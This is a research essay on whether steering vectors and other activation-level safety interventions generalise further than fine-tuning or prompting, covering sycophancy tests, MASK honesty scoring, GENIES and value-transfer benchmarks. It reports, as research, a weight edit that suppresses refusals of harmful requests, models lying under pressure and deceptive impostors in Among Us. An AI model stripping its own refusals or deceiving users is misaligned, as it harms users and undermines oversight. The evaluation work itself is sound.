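A held-out shift, however large, shows which rule a method has learned only if the candidate rules give different answers under it. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop deferring to users. In the training set, the user always suggests the wrong one of two options, and the target is always the right one. The intended rule is to answer as if the user had suggested nothing. A rival rule, to pick whichever option the user did *not* suggest, also fits every training example. Translating the questions into Korean would be a large shift, but both rules would still give the same answers. Letting the user suggest the right option changes only one letter of the prompt, but the two rules then give different answers, because the rival rule now picks the wrong option.

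| Dataset | Example | Ignore the suggestion | Avoid the suggestion | Follow the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Which planet is larger, (A) Saturn or (B) Jupiter? I think it's A. | B | B | **A** |
| Held out | Which metal is denser, (A) gold or (B) silver? I think it's A. | A | **B** | A |

Bold marks a wrong answer. The last column shows the sycophantic model before any intervention, and it gets the held-out question right. A method that had lost all its effect would therefore pass the held-out set, so the developer has to score both questions where the user is right and questions where the user is wrong. A model that ignores the user's suggestions is equally accurate on both, whereas one that follows them does well only when the user is right, and one that avoids them does well only when the user is wrong.

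Steering too strongly can turn the intended rule into the rival one. Suppose the model's knowledge favours the right option by $K$, measured in logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). The user's suggestion adds $s$ to the suggested option, and steering at strength $m$ subtracts $m$ from it. The right option then leads the wrong one by

$$\text{user wrong: } K - s + m \qquad\qquad \text{user right: } K + s - m$$

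With $K = 1$ and $s = 2$, the model answers the training questions correctly at any strength above 1 but gets the held-out ones wrong above 3, so in-distribution accuracy can't distinguish a strength of 2 from a strength of 4. Fine-tuning can overshoot in the same way, since its loss keeps falling as the first margin grows. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, the suggestions were wrong in both training and testing, so the scores would not have shown whether a model had learned to avoid whatever answer was suggested.

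To build such a pair for another behaviour, an experimenter writes down the intended rule and lists the features that always accompany the target response in training. Each feature gives a rival rule, and each rival needs a test set on which it and the intended rule call for different responses. A control set should use equally unfamiliar material on which both rules call for the same response. Here, the control set would be the new questions about metals with a wrong suggestion. A method that passes the control set but fails the test set has probably learned the rival rule. If it fails both, the material may be too unfamiliar.

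Balancing the training data doesn't always remove a rival explanation for a vector's effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised whether A or B, and Yes or No, stood for the behaviour they wanted. Their vectors still moved the model more easily towards one letter or word than the other, and the favoured letter varied between datasets. So it is worth reporting the effect separately for each letter in multiple-choice tests.

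### Steering vectors on new prompts, formats and tasks

Tan and colleagues' study was an early systematic test of steering vectors under distribution shift. They built a vector for each of 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about personality or risky behaviour, and added it to Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at several strengths. They measured how steeply the desired option's lead, in logits, rose with strength. They created the shifts by adding instructions, in either the system prompt or the user's message, that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.

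Steering vectors that worked well without the extra instructions mostly worked well with them, although the average effect was weaker. The rank correlation across datasets was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would be 1 even if the extra instructions halved every effect. Transfer also tended to be worse where the extra instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. That correlation was weak, but it is a concern for safety because developers most need a vector where the model would otherwise misbehave.

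*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested milder prompt changes, again with multiple-choice questions. On questions about hallucination, a difference-of-means vector raised Llama 2 7B's control score from 0.59 to 0.78. Adding a role-play preamble lowered the score to 0.67, a loss of more than half the gain if the preamble doesn't affect the unsteered model's score. On three other models, the same preamble changed the score by at most 0.05.

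Steering vectors can fail even without a distribution shift. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors for 36 behaviours on fresh questions from the datasets used to build them. Steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Vectors were more reliable when the individual contrast pairs differed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations overlapped little. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates badly. An average effect can hide these failures, so a test of generalisation should first record how many in-distribution prompts show the opposite of the intended effect.

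Braun and colleagues also built vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats, some with added instructions or worked examples. All seven kinds did about equally well on plain test questions, but the cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07, so some were almost perpendicular. This looks like another case of underspecification, here among steering vectors.

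Results are worse when the questions themselves change. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions and tested them on 540 new questions. Half posed a choice between two courses of action, and half were open-ended. On both Llama 3 8B and 70B, steering worked on held-out questions from the original datasets but made no obvious difference on either half of the new set.

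It is hard to say why steering failed on these questions. Wording, topic and answer format all changed together, and even the choice questions invited the model to elaborate. The reported score was a behaviour rating multiplied by a coherence rating and averaged over nine behaviours, which could hide success on a few of them. The comparison covered two kinds of steering vector but no prompt or fine-tuned model. If a prompt had raised the score on the same questions, there would be stronger evidence that the failure was specific to steering.

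Steering can work in free text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) built separate vectors from multiple-choice answers and from free-text answers, for five behaviours on three models. It ranked the layers by how well the training activations separated along the steering direction, then tried only the top three. This achieved a median of 97% of the gain from searching all 22 candidate layers with multiple choice, and 90% to 100% with free text, depending on which tokens supplied the activations. The activations also predicted which individual answers would change on some multiple-choice datasets, but did so inconsistently in free text. These experiments don't test transfer between formats, because the free-text vectors were themselves trained on free text.

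Evidence on whether steering vectors transfer to new tasks is mixed. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) moved 36 writing-style vectors from short general questions to summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries, though "tweet style" became stronger. By contrast, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that vectors representing a language transferred without loss. Vectors built on a task about whether one sentence follows from another raised accuracy on school maths from 73.6% to 77.0%, slightly above the 76.5% from vectors built on the maths itself. In a related test, random vectors of the same length scored 3.4 points below the correct language's vector, so the benefit did not come just from disturbing the model's internal state.

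Unlike these studies, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with an output-level method under the same shift. The researchers built every method in English to make Gemma 2 2B bring given concepts into its answers, then tested the methods on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. *Retention* is the gain in the harmonic mean of these scores in the other languages, divided by the gain in English.

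| Method | Concept gain, English → other languages | Loss of relevance, English → other languages | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR (learned steering that varies by token) | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 92% |
| Steering vector trained on text | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.54 → 0.77 | 57% |
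| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 46% |

Difference of means is the only method in the table whose signal comes purely from activations, and it retained the least. It lost relevance and fluency but almost none of its effect on the concept, so measuring only the target behaviour would have made it look like a near-perfect success. The source of the signal is probably not the main cause of the loss. The vector trained on text, which also works at run time, retained only 11 points more than difference of means, while LoRA, which also learns from text but changes the weights, retained 92%. But A-PSR shows that some run-time edits can match LoRA.

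This is limited evidence against the general claim that internal-state methods generalise further. The methods had very different effects in English, the task was to mention concepts rather than behave safely, and there was only one kind of shift.

### Steering written into the weights, then trained over

Companies often fine-tune a model again after someone has made it safer. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether steering survives this. They used five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and two interventions, one that suppressed refusals and one that shortened answers. Each started from a direction $d$ of length 1, found by difference of means. The researchers wrote the edit into the matrices $W$ that add to the residual stream:

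$$W' = W \mp a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

The minus sign weakens whatever those matrices write along $d$, and removes it entirely at $a = 1$. The plus sign amplifies it.

They then trained all the weights of each edited model in two separate ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which they estimate about 0.1% of answers are refusals. Reinforcement learning used prompts from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, with a reward model that scores harmful answers low. The tests were 100 harmful requests and 300 requests for a brief answer to a broad question. The table gives means over the five models.

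| | Original | After steering | Then supervised fine-tuning | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Answer length in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

To measure what survived, they divided the remaining change by the change that steering first produced. For refusal,

$$P = \frac{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{steered}}}$$

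where $R$ is the refusal rate. After supervised fine-tuning, $P$ averaged 0.31, so about 69% of the effect had gone. It ranged from 0.56 on Llama 3 8B to −0.04 on SOLAR 10.7B, where refusals came back completely. After reinforcement learning it averaged 0.98. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the gap doesn't show that reinforcement learning is gentler in general.

Fine-tuning cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, including those in which refusals returned. The models must have recovered their refusals in some other way, which the researchers did not trace. Inspecting the weights after fine-tuning therefore can't replace a behavioural test.

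Glass and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data, which contain roughly 260 refusals, by their estimate, but few examples that directly oppose brevity. A control supports part of this explanation. The same supervised fine-tuning raised refusals in unsteered models only from 90% to 94%, so the return of refusals in steered models was a real reversal. The brevity results fit less well. The three Llama models kept all of their brevity after supervised fine-tuning, but Qwen3-14B kept 29% and SOLAR none, although the data contained few instructions to write at length. No control measures how supervised fine-tuning alone affects length. The researchers also never varied the share of refusals in the training data, which would directly test their explanation.

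The experiments also did not include a second set of models fine-tuned through ordinary output training to refuse less or write briefly. Comparing these with the steered models would show whether steering survives later training better than an output-level change does. The comparison should also cover interventions that *add* refusal, because losing the steering effect made the models safer here.

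### How test information leaks into a method

A method can benefit from test information even if nobody trains on the test set, for example through its contrast pairs. Glass and colleagues took the harmful prompts for their refusal direction and their 100 test requests from the same dataset. Using one dataset for both matters little when each model is compared with its own earlier state, but it would undermine a test of new topics or wording, because prompts from one source tend to have similar topics and wording.

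Choosing the layer and strength on the same questions used for the final score can also inflate that score. Hundia and colleagues searched 110 combinations (22 layers and 5 strengths), with 50 validation questions per behaviour. If every combination had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 68% by luck. The real inflation would be smaller, since all combinations answer the same questions. They avoided this inflation in their final figures by using 50 separate test questions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of the trade-off between behaviour and capability, also has separate validation, test and out-of-distribution sets.

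Choosing an intervention's strength on the shifted test set exaggerates generalisation, while choosing it on the in-distribution test set understates generalisation by inflating the score from which the drop is measured. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector on questions from the set used to build it, then used the same questions and judge for the in-distribution results. Part of the later drop might therefore have appeared on new questions of the same kind. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their English results. It probably made little difference because they chose one strength per method for all concepts, but it could slightly lower the measured retention of methods with an adjustable strength.

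Selecting the test prompts can leak information too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) included a prompt set only if a trial run showed that steering changed the intended behaviour on it, and that this change was clearly larger than the side effects. This makes sense for a study of side effects, which needs steering to have an effect. In a comparison with fine-tuning, the same screen would remove the prompts on which steering fails.

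Judge prompts can also leak information from the test set, though less obviously. If an experimenter rewrites the grading instructions after reading the test answers, the new instructions may fit one method's style, such as stock refusals or polite evasions. A similar problem arises with output-level methods when a developer rewrites a safety prompt after reading its test failures, which amounts to training on the test set by hand.

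### Sealing the tests

Ding and colleagues' benchmark provides a good starting rule. They chose each method's strength once, on calibration questions that appeared in none of the tests, and kept it fixed under every shift. A full comparison needs a few more rules:

1. Before building anything, write down the intended rule, its rivals, every shift and the main score.
2. Assign whole sources, templates and scenarios to one split. Paraphrases of one request must stay together.
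3. Choose layers, strengths, learning rates and prompt wording on in-distribution calibration data, then freeze them.
4. Screen test prompts with people or the unmodified model, never with an intervention under test.
5. Settle the judge's instructions on separate answers from all the methods, with the method names hidden.
6. Run the sealed tests once. Anyone who changes a method after seeing the results needs a new test set.

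Someone who builds neither method should hold the tests, because the choice of shifts could decide the outcome. A team that favoured prompting, for example, could pick shifts that suit it, such as new languages. The custodian needs the training data to find rival rules, but should not see how the trained models behave until the settings are frozen. Supporters of each method can nominate shifts that they expect the other to fail. The custodian then draws the same number at random from each list, adds some separating sets and reports every result.

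When the held-out shift is later fine-tuning, the custodian also has to seal the training data. A builder who knew the data contained refusals could prepare the model for them, and the test would then measure preparation for that one dataset.

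## How should generalisation be scored, and what do existing benchmarks show?

Sealed tests produce rates of good and bad behaviour, which evaluators must then convert into a score for generalisation. Two sensible scores can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Suppose a model misbehaves on 60% of prompts, both in-distribution and under a held-out shift, and two interventions reduce that rate as follows.

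| | In-distribution | Under the shift | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60% | 60% | |
| Method A | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Method B | 30% | 36% | 80% |

Method A removes 50 points of misbehaviour in-distribution and 30 under the shift, so it keeps 60% of its effect. Method B removes 30 points and then 24, so it keeps 80%. By that measure B generalises further, but the model still misbehaves less often under the shift with A, so users are safer with A.

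The last column shows the *retained effect*. With $u$ for the unmodified model's rate of misbehaviour and $m$ for the rate after the intervention, it is

$$R = \frac{u_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{out}}}{u_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{in}}}$$

Yang and colleagues' retention across languages and Glass and colleagues' measure of what survives fine-tuning are both versions of this ratio.

Calculating $R$ requires testing the unmodified model under the shift, and guessing its rate wrongly can reverse the ranking. Suppose the shift lowers the unmodified model's rate from 60% to 40%, while both methods' rates stay as in the table. Under the shift, A then removes only 10 points and keeps 20% of its in-distribution effect, while B removes 4 points and keeps 13%, so A now leads on both measures. The ratio is also unstable when the in-distribution effect is small. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation consistency training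 raised resistance to wrong suggestions by less than a point, and dividing by that gain would mostly magnify noise.

### Comparing methods at equal effect

The two scores disagree because A is stronger in-distribution. An experimenter can remove this difference by weakening A, perhaps by lowering the steering strength or learning rate, until the model misbehaves on 30% of in-distribution prompts with either method. If the weakened A then gives a rate of 42% under the shift, B generalises further, whereas a rate of 33% would mean that A does. The experimenter can't work this out from the original figures, because a method's retained effect may change with its strength.

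Comparing the methods at several in-distribution rates is better still. The experimenter runs each method at a range of settings, plots the rate under the shift against the in-distribution rate, and compares the two curves where they cover the same in-distribution rates. If every setting of method A gives an in-distribution rate below 15% and every setting of method B gives one above 25%, the curves don't cover any of the same rates, and the experiment can't show which method generalises further.

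Researchers in image classification faced the same problem earlier. New classifiers often beat old ones on shifted photographs, but they also beat them on the original test, so it was unclear whether they were more robust or simply more accurate. In 2020, Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called *effective robustness*. They plotted many ordinary classifiers' accuracy under a shift against their accuracy on the standard test, and fitted a curve $\beta$ to the points. A classifier's effective robustness is its height above that curve:

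$$E(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose ordinary classifiers that score 75% on the standard test usually score 63% on the shifted photographs. A classifier that scores 75% and 66% then has an effective robustness of 3 points. Another classifier, scoring 85% and 72%, does better on both tests, but its effective robustness is zero if ordinary classifiers at 85% also reach 72%.

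For safety interventions, one could fit the curve to runs of output-level methods with many strengths, learning rates and random seeds, then check whether internal-state methods lie above it. The comparison is only meaningful within the range those runs cover.

Matching methods by their in-distribution scores works badly when those scores are near 0% or 100%. Two methods can both reach 0%, as they did on the training persona in Gautam and colleagues' tests, even if one leaves the model much closer to misbehaving. Harder in-distribution prompts would reveal the difference, as would the log-odds of misbehaviour where the model's probabilities are available. The match should also be checked on fresh prompts, since scores that agree on 50 questions may do so partly by luck.

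A developer deciding which model to release should still look at the absolute rate under the shift and at capability damage, because they would not weaken a method in deployment just to make a comparison fair.

### Allowing for what the model can do

A method can also fail a shifted test because the underlying model lacks the skill. If a model saw little Spanish in pretraining, a poor score on Spanish prompts says little about the intervention. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, dealt with this in a study of *reward models*, which score a model's responses. Theirs picked which of two responses followed an instruction better. They tuned each one on a source dataset, tested it on a different target dataset, and defined two scores, *elicitation* and *differential elicitation*:

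$$\text{El} = \frac{S}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

- $S$ is the accuracy on the target dataset after tuning on the source dataset.
- $T$, the *target-tuned capability*, estimates the best accuracy the model could reach. It is the accuracy after tuning on up to 650 examples from the target dataset itself, with whichever available method does best. Where the target contained a give-away cue, the researchers used a cleaned version.
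- $Z$ is the accuracy on the target dataset with no tuning, when the model simply picks the response to which it gives the higher average log-probability per token.

Elicitation is roughly the share of examples a model gets right out of those it could get right. Differential elicitation subtracts the share the model would have got right anyway. Three of the paper's LoRA results show how much the two measures can differ.

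| Source → target | $S$ | $Z$ | $T$ | El | DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles → sycophancy | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Maths → personality traits | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.65 | −0.22 |
| Code → requests for wrong answers | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In the maths row, tuning made the model worse, even though elicitation was 0.65. In the code row, the tuned model's accuracy was 42%, below the 50% expected from random choice, even though differential elicitation was 0.25. Random choice would have had a differential elicitation of 0.33 there, because the untuned model was usually wrong. A method can therefore get a positive score just by stopping the model from following a bad rule, without teaching it a better one.

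Measuring target-tuned capability by tuning on the target dataset may teach the model a new skill as well as draw out an old one. Clymer and colleagues suspected this when a 7-billion-parameter model reached 99% on logic puzzles about ranking materials by density. If tuning does teach a new skill, $T$ is too high and both scores are too small in magnitude. Neither formula includes accuracy on the *source* data, so the scores don't show whether two methods were equally effective in-distribution.

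### What GENIES found in 2023

The researchers built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. Six contain *extreme* shifts, which are large changes, such as from code to history or from English to Spanish. The other two contain *probing* shifts, which test for a particular wrong rule, as the rival-rule test sets described earlier do.

After LoRA tuning on Python problems, LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. On the probing shifts, however, tuned models chose blatantly disobedient responses when the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. Across all the shifts, the tuned model's choices matched the correct label on 66% of examples and matched the untuned model's choice on 70%. Much of the transfer may therefore have come from a preference for text to which the model assigned high probability.

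The paper also compared several tuning methods. *Mass Mean Shift* (MMS) computes the difference between the mean activations for good and bad responses. It uses last-token activations from the 48 attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens) that best separate the two on the source data. For a new pair of responses, it checks whether the difference between their activations points the same way. LAT does something similar with whole layers, and CCS searches for a truth direction without labels. LoRA and prompt-tuning, which learns artificial input vectors, instead train on the reward model's final score. The table gives differential elicitation in per cent, with in-distribution accuracy in the last column.

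| Method | 15 curated shifts | Extreme shifts | Probing shifts | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | 12 | 7 | 14 | 86 |
| LAT (same prompt as MMS) | 9 | 1 | 13 | 84 |
| CCS | 4 | −20 | 16 | 53 |
| LoRA | 4 | 7 | 9 | 94 |
| Prompt-tuning | −1 | −6 | 9 | 84 |
| Random choice | −1 | −24 | 8 | 50 |

On the 15 curated shifts that make up the GENIES benchmark, MMS scored 12% and LoRA 4%, although LoRA had higher in-distribution accuracy (0.94 against 0.86). A method that reached target-tuned capability on every curated shift would score about 48%. Across all the extreme shifts, MMS and LoRA tied at 7%.

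To compare methods at equal effect, we should match them on accuracy on the source data. The paper's accuracy column doesn't allow this, because the paper averages it over the target datasets. It apparently shows how well each method learns a target dataset from that dataset's own examples. LAT, the internal method, and prompt-tuning both score 84% in this column, and LAT leads by 10 points on the curated shifts. That favours LAT, though without a proper match.

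Scores for the individual shifts show where MMS's lead came from. LoRA scored higher on eight of the 15 shifts and MMS on seven, and two shifts account for nearly all of MMS's advantage. Over the other 13, the two methods were level on average. (These scores average 14.5% for MMS and 8% for LoRA, somewhat above the headline figures, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

In one of the two decisive shifts, the better response was always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target data. LoRA scored zero and MMS 63%, but random choice scored 52%. In terms of accuracy, this means LoRA chose the shorter response almost every time, and MMS was right about 60% of the time. MMS mostly avoided the length rule but didn't learn much about following instructions.

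The other decisive shift was from training on general instructions and exam questions to testing on sycophancy. MMS was right about 74% of the time and LoRA about 42%, but the training data made a larger difference than the method. LoRA scored 94% on the same test when trained on pattern puzzles instead, as in the first row of the elicitation table. Replacing six of the 650 original training examples with examples from the target distribution also greatly improved LoRA's result.

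MMS also had better-calibrated probabilities than LoRA, with an error of 0.30 against 0.37, but the researchers had fitted an extra calibration step for MMS on the source data. Random choice had the lowest error, 0.01, because always giving 50% confidence and being right half the time is perfect calibration.

### The curated shifts and LoRA's failures

The 15 shifts favour MMS because the researchers wanted a diverse set on which models did not generalise well after standard fine-tuning, which here meant LoRA. That makes sense for a benchmark that should leave room for improvement, but it is a poor basis for comparing LoRA with other methods.

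To see the bias, suppose two methods each score 0 on half of all shifts and 20 on the other half, independently of one another, so both average 10. If a researcher keeps only the shifts on which the first method scored 0, that method averages 0 and the other still averages 10. In GENIES the methods' scores were correlated, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

Averaging over all extreme and all probing shifts avoids this particular selection. On these averages, MMS and LoRA tied on the extreme shifts, and MMS led by five points on the probing shifts, where LoRA scored only one point above random choice. The 2023 results therefore give some evidence that internal methods generalise better when a wrong rule also fits the training data, but no evidence that they handle large changes better in general.

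Designers of a benchmark for comparing methods could select shifts by the gap between $T$ and $Z$, which measures how much the untuned model could improve. They would have to estimate $T$ without relying on any of the methods being compared. In GENIES, LoRA gave the best result on 81% of target datasets, so it also largely determined $T$.

### Why judging is not the same as writing

Models in these experiments chose between two finished responses, and MMS read the activations without changing them. To affect what a model writes, a developer would have to add the direction to the activations. A direction that separates good responses from bad ones may have little effect when added, or may damage the text. A model also takes its earlier tokens as input when it writes, so a small early change can alter the rest of the answer.

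The output-level method is also unusual, because LoRA trained the reward model on a single score from a newly added final layer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains on token probabilities. So neither method matches what a developer would do to make a chatbot safer.

Clymer and colleagues point out that average accuracy would no longer be enough if a reward model that generalises well were used to train a chatbot. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever responses score highest, including bad ones that the reward model overrates. A reward model that is right on 95% of ordinary pairs could still be a poor guide if the chatbot learns to produce the kinds of responses that the reward model misjudges in the other 5%.

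### How training on one value affects others

A more recent benchmark does test what models write. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on many others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding unnecessary padding.

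They trained two Olmo 3 and two Qwen3 base models using each of two methods. Preference training (DPO) used 4,000 pairs of responses per value from existing datasets, and supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 synthetic examples per value. Only 49 of the values had enough preference data, so the results form a table of 49 trained values by 66 tested ones for each model and method. The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and a language model rated how well each response followed the tested value.

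If $a$ is the average rating for value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ is the rating afterwards, the transfer score is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5 because it closes half the remaining gap to 1, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5 because it loses half the starting rating. An earlier version of the score divided the change by $1 - a$, where $a$ is the starting rating, for both rises and falls, so a small fall from a rating near 1 could give a very large negative score. On Qwen3 8B after DPO, the lowest entry was −6.20 with the earlier formula and −0.79 with the new one. The new formula also reduced the average size of the effect on untrained values from 0.38 to 0.18, but it barely changed the ranking of the entries. Averages of ratios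 can depend heavily on the denominator, which is a good reason to publish the raw rates alongside them.

Training moved models towards the intended value by 26% to 42% on average, depending on the model and method, and moved other values less. The same values tended to move together across models. With the same training method, the rank correlation between any two models' tables was 0.87 to 0.94. Between DPO and supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.58 to 0.69, and it stayed at or below 0.69 even when both methods were used on the same model.

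These correlations suggest three rules for comparing internal-state and output-level methods. The first is to test both on the same pairs of trained and held-out behaviours and compare the results pair by pair. Some values are evidently closely related, so a method will appear to generalise well if its held-out behaviours happen to be closely related to the one it was trained on.

The second is to include at least two output-level methods. A correlation of 0.65 between the transfer patterns of steering and supervised fine-tuning would not by itself show that working on activations changes how behaviour generalises, because DPO and supervised fine-tuning, both output-level, already differ that much. Their different data and starting models may explain part of the gap, which is another reason to hold the information fixed.

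The third is to add more behaviours and training sets before adding more models. This applies only to the pattern of transfer, because rank correlations ignore effect sizes. The four models also came from only two families.

The models' tables may be alike partly because almost any fine-tuning raises some values and lowers others, regardless of which value the data teaches. Training a model on the same amount of value-neutral data and scoring it in the same way would show how much of the similarity comes from this effect.

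Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the tables before training. For each value they computed a *persona vector*, the difference between mean activations on responses that follow the value and on responses that oppose it. Similarity between two values' vectors had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with transfer between the values, compared with 0.05 for similarity between their written descriptions. An experimenter could use such predictions to choose both near and distant held-out behaviours. It would be wise to choose some by other means too, since distances measured on activations might favour methods that work on activations.

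### Honesty apart from knowledge

When a model gives a false answer, it may be lying or mistaken, and a new topic or harder questions will produce more mistakes even if honesty is unchanged. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lying from mistakes. It elicits the model's belief with a plain question, then pressures the model to say something else and compares the two answers. A model is *honest* if it doesn't contradict its stated belief, and *accurate* if that belief is correct.

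Suppose a model answers a plain question by naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Later, a system prompt tells it to convince a customer that the capital is Canberra. If the model were scored only on accuracy, it would get credit for lying by answering "Canberra" and lose credit for honestly answering "Sydney".

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as having more than 1,500 examples of six kinds, including invented statistics, requests for disinformation, and requests to continue drafts that contain falsehoods. In one kind, the system prompt supplies the facts, so the test needs no separate question about beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Like target-tuned capability, MASK separates what a model can do from what it does under pressure, but it does this for each question rather than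 for a whole dataset.

### A steering result on MASK

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses MASK as an out-of-distribution test for an honesty vector. The vector comes from 50 scenarios in which Llama 3.3 70B plays an agent that has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. One system prompt tells the model to report the mistake truthfully and another tells it to deflect. A linear classifier trained on the activations from the two kinds of response provides the honesty direction and a threshold between honest and dishonest.

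They then steered in three ways. The simplest adds the same vector at every token. StTP changes only activations on the dishonest side of the threshold, moving them to a fixed point far on the honest side. StMP reflects the same activations across the threshold, so those that look more dishonest move further. The table compares results on 112 new scenarios of the original kind with those on MASK, and gives the loss on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark.

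| Steering method | Honesty score, original kind (24 before) | Honest answers on MASK (53.6% before) | Loss on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same vector everywhere | 75 | 77.1% | about 13 |
| StTP | 77 | 81.2% | about 16 |
| StMP | 62 | 75.5% | about 3 |

All three methods transferred well, and the ranking problem from methods A and B appears again. StMP's gain on MASK was 58% of its gain on the original scenarios, compared with 52% for StTP, yet StTP produced more honest answers on both tests. These percentages are only a rough guide to retained effect, because one test uses a judge's score from 0 to 100 and the other counts honest answers. The loss of knowledge was also much larger with StTP.

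How far MASK differs from the training data is debatable, because in both a prompt pushes the model to mislead someone. Gains were largest for known facts and for facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for tasks less like the training scenarios, such as those on statistics.

A harder test used a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave in many unrelated ways. The copy scored 46.2% for honesty on MASK, compared with 56.3% for the original model in that experiment. StTP with the original model's vector raised the copy's score to 79.4%. This gain of 33 points exceeds the original model's gain of 28, so the retained effect is 120%, although the copy's final score is slightly lower than the original's with StTP. StTP was less effective against other misbehaviour. On a separate test, it reduced the copy's rate of misaligned answers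 from 40.7% to 24.2%, compared with zero for the original model.

Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the other players. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The researchers attribute the rise to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably harms capabilities. But StTP lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, so some of its effect on the win rate may come from the impostors playing worse. Counting lies in the transcripts would measure honesty more directly than counting wins.

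None of this tests whether steering generalises further than an output-level method. The researchers did not test an honesty prompt or a fine-tuned model on MASK, although they discuss AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which prompting beat steering. They compare their 60% reduction in dishonesty with the 15% that Wang and colleagues achieved by steering in 2025, and attribute much of the difference to better training data and choice of layer. If they are right, the data and layer used to build a vector can matter as much for its generalisation as the decision to steer.

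### The comparison that is still missing

None of these three benchmarks has yet supplied the comparison that the claim requires.

| Benchmark | Methods tested | Task | Equal in-distribution effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIES | Internal and output-level | Choosing between responses | No |
| Value-transfer matrix | Output-level only | Writing responses | No |
| MASK, in the steering study | Internal-state only | Writing responses | No |

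The value-transfer matrix would be the easiest to extend. Its diagonal, where the trained and tested values are the same, measures something close to the in-distribution effect, and the other entries measure transfer. Liu and colleagues also have a persona vector for every value, and for the smaller models they computed a second set from the response pairs they used for DPO. So far they have steered with persona vectors only to choose a layer. Someone could steer with the second set at several strengths, find the strength that matches DPO on the diagonal for each value, and then compare the other entries. Each comparison would be between an internal-state method and an output-level one that used the same information and had an equal effect on the trained value, tested on a value neither was trained on. Other shifts, such as a new language or a longer conversation, would still need their own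 test sets.

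## How can training budgets and tuning effort be matched?

Two methods can reach the same in-distribution effect after very different amounts of work. One team may have compared a hundred steering strengths while another fine-tuned a model once with default settings. Any difference in performance under distribution shift might then come from the extra search. Effort also takes several forms, and matching the methods on some of them creates mismatches on others.

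### What there is to match

| Budget | What to count | Why it is hard to match |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Prompts and responses used to build the method | A written instruction may use none |
| Label information | What each example reveals | A full target response reveals more than the label "harmful" |
| Gradient steps | Updates to the weights or to a learned vector | Difference of means takes none |
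| Compute | Processing used for building and tuning | Training costs more per example than running the model |
| Trainable parameters | Numbers that training can change | A vector has far fewer than most LoRA additions |
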